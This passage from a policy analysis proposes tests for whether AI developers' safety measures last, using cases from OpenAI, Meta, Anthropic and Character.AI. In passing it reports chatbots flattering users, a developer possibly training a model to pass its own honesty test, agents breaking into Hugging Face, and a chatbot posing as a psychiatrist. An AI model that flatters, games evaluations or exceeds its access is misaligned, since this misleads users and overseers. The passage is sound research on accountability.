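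**A credible regulator.** The threat of a regulator stepping in is least credible in the United States. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can close a reactor, but the state attorneys general who enforce the new AI laws can mostly seek only fines that are tiny compared with a large developer's revenue. The European Commission has stronger powers, because it can ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. Even a regulator like the NRC would have less control over AI than over nuclear power, because anyone can copy a model once its developer has published the weights, and Chinese developers would be outside a US regulator's reach.

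Few buyers of AI products can judge their quality, apart from businesses that run their own tests. The AI Safety Index grades companies rather than individual products, and a person choosing a chatbot sees nothing like the safety stars on a new car's window sticker. A published score for sycophancy might help ordinary users, but it would work less well than crash ratings do for cars, because many people prefer a chatbot that flatters them and hardly anyone prefers a car that protects them poorly in a crash. A developer could also train a model to pass a known test much faster than a carmaker can redesign a car, as xAI may have done to meet its own limit for dishonesty.

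Ratings of AI products would do least to prevent weapons misuse and loss of control. Car buyers will pay for a good crash rating because it means the car better protects their own families. A safeguard that stops someone else from making a chemical weapon protects strangers, so even a buyer who could judge its quality perfectly would have little reason to pay more for it.

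## Tests for telling a lasting change in incentives from a temporary response

King and Lenox could test the chemical industry's promises because US plants had to report their toxic releases every year, whether or not their owners had promised anything. AI developers leave no comparable record. Their safety fixes also tend to coincide with lawsuits, press coverage, new models and new laws, any of which could explain why a product improved.

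GPT-5 flattered users less than GPT-4o, but it was also more capable, so it might have handled some conversations better even if nobody at OpenAI had worried about flattery.

Companies' own accounts can't show whether a change in incentives will last, because companies disclose what suits them. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) checked, for 1,901 AI incidents, whether the companies involved had warned investors about that type of risk in their securities filings. The filings covered half of the incidents that the researchers could match to a company, almost always because the company had already listed the risk. They covered failures of AI systems far more often than harms to society. The results suggest that companies add a missing risk only where somebody can hold them accountable for the harm.

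Wang and colleagues faced the same problem when they scored the 2023 White House commitments. They recommended that future signatories report publicly after, say, six months, partly to show whether they had done anything they wouldn't have done anyway.

### Six tests

Outsiders can see what a company does when a safeguard becomes inconvenient, and whether it behaves differently where nobody can compel it to keep the safeguard, though they can't see what it gains or loses each month by keeping it.

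| Test | Suggests a lasting change | Suggests a temporary response |
|---|---|---|
| Is the measure as strong a year after attention faded? | Outside tests give results at least as good | The company has loosened the measure, or results have worsened |
| Did the company accept a measurable loss? | It gave up users, revenue or time that it could have kept | The measure cost little or saved money |
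| Did rivals adopt it without a legal duty? | Competitors added it unprompted | Only companies facing lawsuits or rules added it |
| Is it offered where no law requires it? | Users everywhere get it | Users get it only where a law or court demands it |
| Did the metric or release rule that caused the harm change? | The company decides launches differently | The company repaired one product and kept the same targets |
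| Was the next, different hazard caught sooner? | The company found it before it hurt anyone | Victims, reporters or regulators found it |

The year should start when coverage and new lawsuits die down, not when the company makes the fix. On that basis, it is too early to judge OpenAI's work on sycophancy, because nine states sued the company between June and October 2026. Court orders also complicate the test. Meta has to keep most of the measures in its teen safety settlement for ten years, so their survival to 2028 would be weak evidence of what Meta would choose. The settlement's strictest limits lapse in 2031 unless rivals join, and Meta's decision then will be more informative.

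The loss a company accepts to keep a safety measure shows how strong its reason for the measure is. Anthropic's weapons classifiers may well last because they now add only about 1% to computing, so their survival doesn't show that Anthropic would keep an expensive safeguard. A loss is evidence of lasting change only if the company keeps accepting it after scrutiny ends. OpenAI lost time to its delays in August and September 2026, but regulators were watching then, and under scrutiny a company that has changed behaves like one that is merely embarrassed.

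How much Meta loses depends on which part of the settlement one measures. A team led by Dimitri Christakis of Seattle Children's used phone records from 1,803 young Android users to estimate whom the new rules would affect, according to the Polish site naTemat's *Meta ma odciąć nastolatkom Instagram w nocy. Badacze już wiedzą, dokąd uciekną*. A two-hour limit on Facebook and Instagram would affect only 7.7% of the teenagers, because the two apps took up about a fifth of their time on social media. If Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube adopted the same limit, it would affect 63.1%. The block between midnight and 6 a.m. would affect far more people than Meta's two-hour limit, 77.8% of the Facebook and Instagram users in the sample. These estimates are based on past behaviour, and Christakis is an expert witness in lawsuits about social media.

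One test is whether rivals copy a measure when the law doesn't require it. If they do, they presumably expect it to be profitable, or at least not to lose them many customers. TikTok's copying of Meta fails this test. Keller found that TikTok's settlement with Alabama borrowed some of Meta's wording but contained weaker product commitments, and TikTok agreed to them only to end a lawsuit. OpenAI came closer to passing when it matched Anthropic's promise of access for outside evaluators, although the Hugging Face break-in had given it its own reasons to do so.

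Meta again provides the clearest example of a company offering a safeguard only in some places. *Time limits and a midnight cutoff* (Ortutay and Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that the new limits apply only in the United States. Pat McFadden, a British cabinet minister, said his government expected Meta to give teenagers in the UK the same protection, according to Engadget's *Meta's latest teen safety commitments are US-only (for now)*. Meta and the gaming platform Roblox did promise the Philippine government time limits and stronger age checks, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settlement opens new front in global fight over social media harm* (2026). Both companies made that promise in a meeting with officials, so it is weak evidence that either wanted the measures for its own reasons.

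A company can also pass the test for the wrong reason. One worldwide version of a product is often cheaper to maintain than several, so a developer may extend a safeguard to countries that don't require it just to save on engineering costs.

Checking a developer's metrics and release rules is the most direct test of its incentives. After releasing an update in April 2025 that flattered users, OpenAI promised to let sycophancy block a launch, but that autumn it still set a target for more daily active users. Meta's settlement has a similar gap. Jennifer King pointed out to Bansal and Hendrix that it doesn't address infinite scroll, which keeps loading new posts. Arturo Béjar, the former Meta safety leader, told Ortutay and Grantham-Philips that the agreement lets Meta define harm, and compared the daily limit to allowing teenagers two hours of cigarettes.

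The last test is to look at how the company handles a different hazard, because it can repair one fault without looking for others. Recording who discovered each hazard, and how long after it began, is more useful than counting incidents, since a company that monitors its products better will find and report more incidents. If a company used to learn about faults from lawsuits and now learns about them from its own tests before release, it has improved even if its list of known faults is longer.

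### Tracking what companies change

A researcher can save dated copies of a company's safety policy, compare each version with the previous one line by line, and check whether the company announced every difference. *Silent Revision* (2026) does this for the safety frameworks of frontier developers. In its February 2026 revision, for example, Anthropic removed a commitment about deleting model weights. It had announced that it was dropping hard unilateral commitments in general but didn't mention this one.

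A close reading can also find promises that remain. In the revised policy, Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment as needed to contain catastrophic risk, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. This is much narrower than the old promise to pause, because it applies only when rivals are far behind and a delay would hurt Anthropic the least.

Comparing versions of a safety framework shows that the text changed but not why. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind and xAI both updated their frameworks during the study, and that some commitments became weaker without a clear justification. A company may have learned that a rule was badly designed, or it may have loosened a rule that was in its way. Its staff may also have become stricter in practice while the public document became vaguer. The paper recommends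 that companies publish a log of changes with the reason for each. California's rule that large developers must justify material changes to their frameworks should also make the reasons easier to identify.

Late publication is also worth tracking. According to Gallagher, xAI's first draft framework, in February 2025, was mostly placeholders, and a fuller version followed in August, six months after the company's own deadline.

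### Repeated outside testing

Researchers can learn little about how a product behaves from policies, so they also need to ask it the same questions repeatedly. A company can change a model but keep the model's name, and a business that customises a model can accidentally weaken its safety training.

Whether a series of scores shows an improvement can depend on where it starts. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) ran the same sycophancy test on three generations of Google's Gemini models, which averaged 1.43, 1.83 and 1.48, with higher scores meaning more sycophancy. A researcher who started with the second generation would report a clear improvement, but one who started with the first would find that Google had only returned to its original level, because the difference between the first and last scores is within the range of chance.

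Test scores also change a good deal for no obvious reason. *The Moving Target* (2026) followed four families of open models through successive releases. The typical change between releases was about 7 percentage points on safety tests and 13 on fairness tests. A 6-point rise in a chatbot's safety score after a scandal may therefore be ordinary variation.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a way to measure the smallest change a test can detect. The researchers tested unchanged models more than once to see how much the results varied by chance. Then they deliberately damaged the models by training them on medical advice, varying the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all. A test that misses a known amount of damage will probably also miss a company's gradual loosening of a safeguard. One change showed up only in particular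 kinds of behaviour, so a single overall score would have missed it.

Comparing models from many companies can show whether an embarrassment at one company changed its rivals' products. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 models from eight companies. Each message described a decision and which way the user was leaning, and the researchers counted the arguments each model gave for and against. They found no clear trend in the balance of arguments by release date. If the ridicule of GPT-4o had given the whole industry a reason to be candid, newer models should have been more balanced. However, the decisions were mostly about topics such as saving, lottery tickets and sharing money, so the test might not detect the extravagant praise that users had complained about.

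More encouragingly, participants in the same study's experiment with about 1,500 people found a deliberately more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. This agrees with Naveed and Fain's finding that extra flattery brings a developer little. However, the ordinary chatbot already favoured the user's side, giving 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it.

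### Safety scores that rise with capability

A chatbot's safety score can improve because its developer worked on safety or because the developer built a more capable model. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how often the second explanation might apply. They combined the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reading, into one capability score for each model. The score is the weighted mix of tests on which the models differed most, and it captured about 71% of the variation among them. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are the same, zero means they are unrelated, and a negative figure means more capable models tended to do worse on safety.

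Scores on around half of the benchmarks largely rose with capability. The correlation with capability was 82.2% for ETHICS, a test of recognising moral considerations, and 81.2% for TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite common misconceptions. Both figures are close to the 81.5% correlation between the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, the two main US college admission tests. On other benchmarks, more capable models did worse. They were more sycophantic (−66.8%) and knew more that could help someone make biological weapons (−87.5%).

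Some harms shrink as models become more capable, whatever the developer's incentives are. Users still benefit, but a better score on these harms doesn't show that the company now gains more from safety. As an invented example, suppose an honesty score has usually risen 4 points for every 10-point gain in general capability. After a scandal, a developer releases a model that scores 20 points higher on capability and 9 points higher on honesty. The capability gain accounts for 8 of those 9 points, and the remaining point is too small to distinguish from chance.

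Ren and colleagues tested models that are now old, and some of the relationships they found have since changed. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites SYCON Bench, a 2025 benchmark of 17 models, in which larger models and those trained to reason resisted sycophancy better, while training on human preferences made models more sycophantic. Part of the reversal may come from a difference between the tests, since the older one measured whether a model repeats the answer a user prefers, and SYCON Bench measures how soon a model gives way when the user keeps pushing. A researcher therefore has to check the link with capability again for each test and each generation of models.

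The most thorough follow-up is about AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models. One of them, R-Judge, asks models to judge whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. Its headline score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" answers that are correct. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" catches all of them and is right 52.7% of the time. Its F1 is 2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) = 0.69, higher than that of five of the 21 real models with valid results.

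Whether R-Judge tracks capability also depends on the score used. A score that weights safe and unsafe records equally had a correlation of 0.71 with general knowledge, but a score for recognising harmless records had a correlation of only 0.16. A company could report whichever score had improved.

The benchmarks also gave conflicting results about which models were safe. Llama-3.1-8B was the best of 18 models at not carrying out harmful tasks, but it recognised only 4% of R-Judge's harmless records as harmless. The apparent trade-off between these two abilities was strong among the first seven models tested and disappeared when the researchers had tested 18. Anyone comparing a handful of frontier developers could find a false pattern in the same way.

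Safety work can still be measured. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, concludes that capability and safety improve only partly together, and that safety training reduced agents' vulnerabilities by substantially more than greater capability alone would predict. That extra reduction is the part worth tracking. But even a good benchmark leaves out some of the danger. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that GPT-5 answers far better than the much older GPT-2 but may be less safe, because it can help with harmful work such as designing weapons.

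### Comparing places with and without a law

If a law applies in one place but not another, researchers can use the second place to estimate what would have happened without the law. For example, they could send the same risky prompts to a chatbot from both places, before and after the law takes effect.

| | Harmful replies before | Harmful replies after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the law applies | 20% | 8% | 12 points |
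| Elsewhere | 20% | 14% | 6 points |

Harmful replies fell by 6 points even where no law required it, perhaps because of a better model or bad publicity. The researchers assume that the place with the law would have had the same drop without it, so they credit the law with only the other 6 points of the decline there.

This estimate is too low if the law also changed the product elsewhere. Developers often release one version nationwide because it is cheaper to maintain. Suppose the rate of harmful replies would have fallen only to 18% everywhere without the law. The law then reduced the rate by 10 percentage points where it applies and by 4 points elsewhere, but the comparison subtracts those 4 points as if they would have happened anyway. If the developer had released the same version in both places, the rate would have fallen to 8% in each, and the estimated effect of the law would have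 been zero.

The law can also look more effective than it is if a company moves engineers from its general product to the version the law covers, because the general product may then improve more slowly than it otherwise would have.

The sample also has to be large. With 500 prompts in each of the four measurements, the 6-point estimate has a margin of error slightly above 6 points, so the researchers couldn't rule out that the law had no effect. With 2,000 prompts in each, the margin falls to about 3 points.

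For chatbots, the best test may come from SB 243, the California law that requires a companion chatbot's operator to remind users it knows are minors to take a break. A researcher could open test accounts for minors and adults in California and in a state without such a law. If the company reminds minors in both states, comparing the states won't isolate the law's effect, but the researcher can still compare minors with adults on the same app to see whether the company treats the protected group differently. Comparing groups of users wouldn't work for SB 53, the law on frontier developers, because a safety framework or a weapons classifier covers every user of a model.

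Meta's settlement could provide a comparison within the United States. Meta promises the new protections "in participating US states and territories" (*Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General*, 2026). Georgia joined the settlement, but Florida didn't. If Meta leaves out Florida's teenagers, researchers can compare them with Georgia's. If Meta includes Florida to keep its product simple, comparing the two states will show no effect, however much the settlement achieved.

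Researchers also have to check whether a law has changed what users experience. Australia banned social media for children under 16 in December 2025, but The Korea Times cites studies that found 80% of minors still using it months later. A comparison of Australia with another country would then measure the effect of a ban that most children were evading.

### What share prices can show

An incident that drives away a company's customers or leads to fines should lower its share price. Financial researchers estimate the effect with an *event study*, which compares a share's movement over a few days with the movement expected from the rest of the market. Suppose a company worth $500 billion, whose shares usually move in line with the market, discloses a serious failure. Over two days its shares fall 2% while the market rises 1%. The difference of 3 percentage points, or $15 billion, is roughly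 what investors think the failure will cost. If preventing it would have cost $1 billion, shareholders have a strong reason to demand better safety work. Repeating the calculation for later incidents would show whether investors still react after press coverage fades.

Researchers have applied the method to AI, but mostly to good news. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) compared the returns of companies whose shares move strongly with AI news and companies whose shares don't. The gap widened around major model releases, but an important part of it built up gradually at other times. News of a safety failure can also emerge over months, in which case a window of a few days will capture only part of its cost.

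Safety incidents are harder to study for other reasons. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) notes that many incidents concern one model, application or group of customers, so they may hardly affect the market as a whole. News about AI privacy and security also overlaps with ordinary cybersecurity risk, which investors already take into account. OpenAI has postponed its listing, so it has no public share price. The effect of a chatbot failure at Google or Meta may be hard to detect among the many other things that move the value of such large companies. *Whose Risks Count?* proposes linking its incidents to fines, lawsuits and share returns, which would show whether the incidents that companies left out of their filings cost them anything.

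Meta's settlement shows how easily one could misread a change in share price. Meta expected to record a legal expense of about $10 billion that its earlier forecast had not included, which should have lowered its value. But the states at trial had been seeking about $200 billion, so investors who had feared a much larger judgment could have bought the shares on the day Meta agreed to pay. A rise in the price would then reflect their relief, and would not show that harming teenagers had cost Meta nothing.

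### The tests applied to four cases

| Test | OpenAI's sycophancy fixes | Character.AI's limits for under-18s | Anthropic's promise to pause | Meta's settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As strong a year after attention faded? | Unknown: new lawsuits keep attention high | Unknown: the company is bankrupt and selling the app | No: Anthropic dropped it within two and a half years | Unknown: it dates from August 2026 |
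| Measurable loss? | Partly: GPT-5 disappointed some users, and OpenAI then made ChatGPT friendlier | Probably not: the average user cost more in computing than they brought in | No: Anthropic never had to pause | Partly: less use at night, but under a court order |
| Rivals adopted it without a legal duty? | Unknown: 54 models show no clear trend | Unknown | Partly: others made similar promises, then weakened them | No: TikTok took weaker terms to settle a lawsuit |
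| Offered where no law requires it? | Yes | Yes, though lawsuits and a bill were pending | Yes, while it lasted | No: US only, apart from a promise to the Philippines |
| Metric or release rule changed? | Partly: sycophancy can block a launch, but OpenAI set a new target for daily users | Partly: open-ended chat ended for minors and continued for adults | No: published reports replaced the pause | Partly: Meta hides likes from teenagers but keeps infinite scroll |
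| Next hazard caught sooner? | No, then yes: agents broke into Hugging Face, but OpenAI later held back GPT-6.1 Astra | No, if Pennsylvania is right about a chatbot posing as a psychiatrist | Perhaps: Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos | Unknown |

The answers don't add up to a score, because a "yes" can mean very different things. Character.AI limited teenagers' chats when no law required it, but it probably lost money on those users, so the limits may not show that it acted on principle. A "no" can also mislead. Anthropic failed the test of time in February 2026, but that spring it restricted the release of Mythos because of a different hazard, the model's skill at finding software vulnerabilities. This fits Karnofsky's argument that Anthropic can judge its models more honestly without the promise to pause. But restricting a release costs less than halting development, so the episode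 doesn't show what Anthropic would do if it faced the larger loss.

Some of the unknowns depend on decisions that companies haven't made yet, such as how Character.AI's buyer will treat new teenage users. Others depend on data that companies hold. Meta's auditor will see the company's internal figures, but the public probably won't. Outsiders could repeat Christakis's study with phone records from 2027, when the limits will have been in force for some time. They would also need to count the hours that teenagers spend on TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat, because in Meta's own figures a teenager who moved to another app would look the same as one who had cut down.
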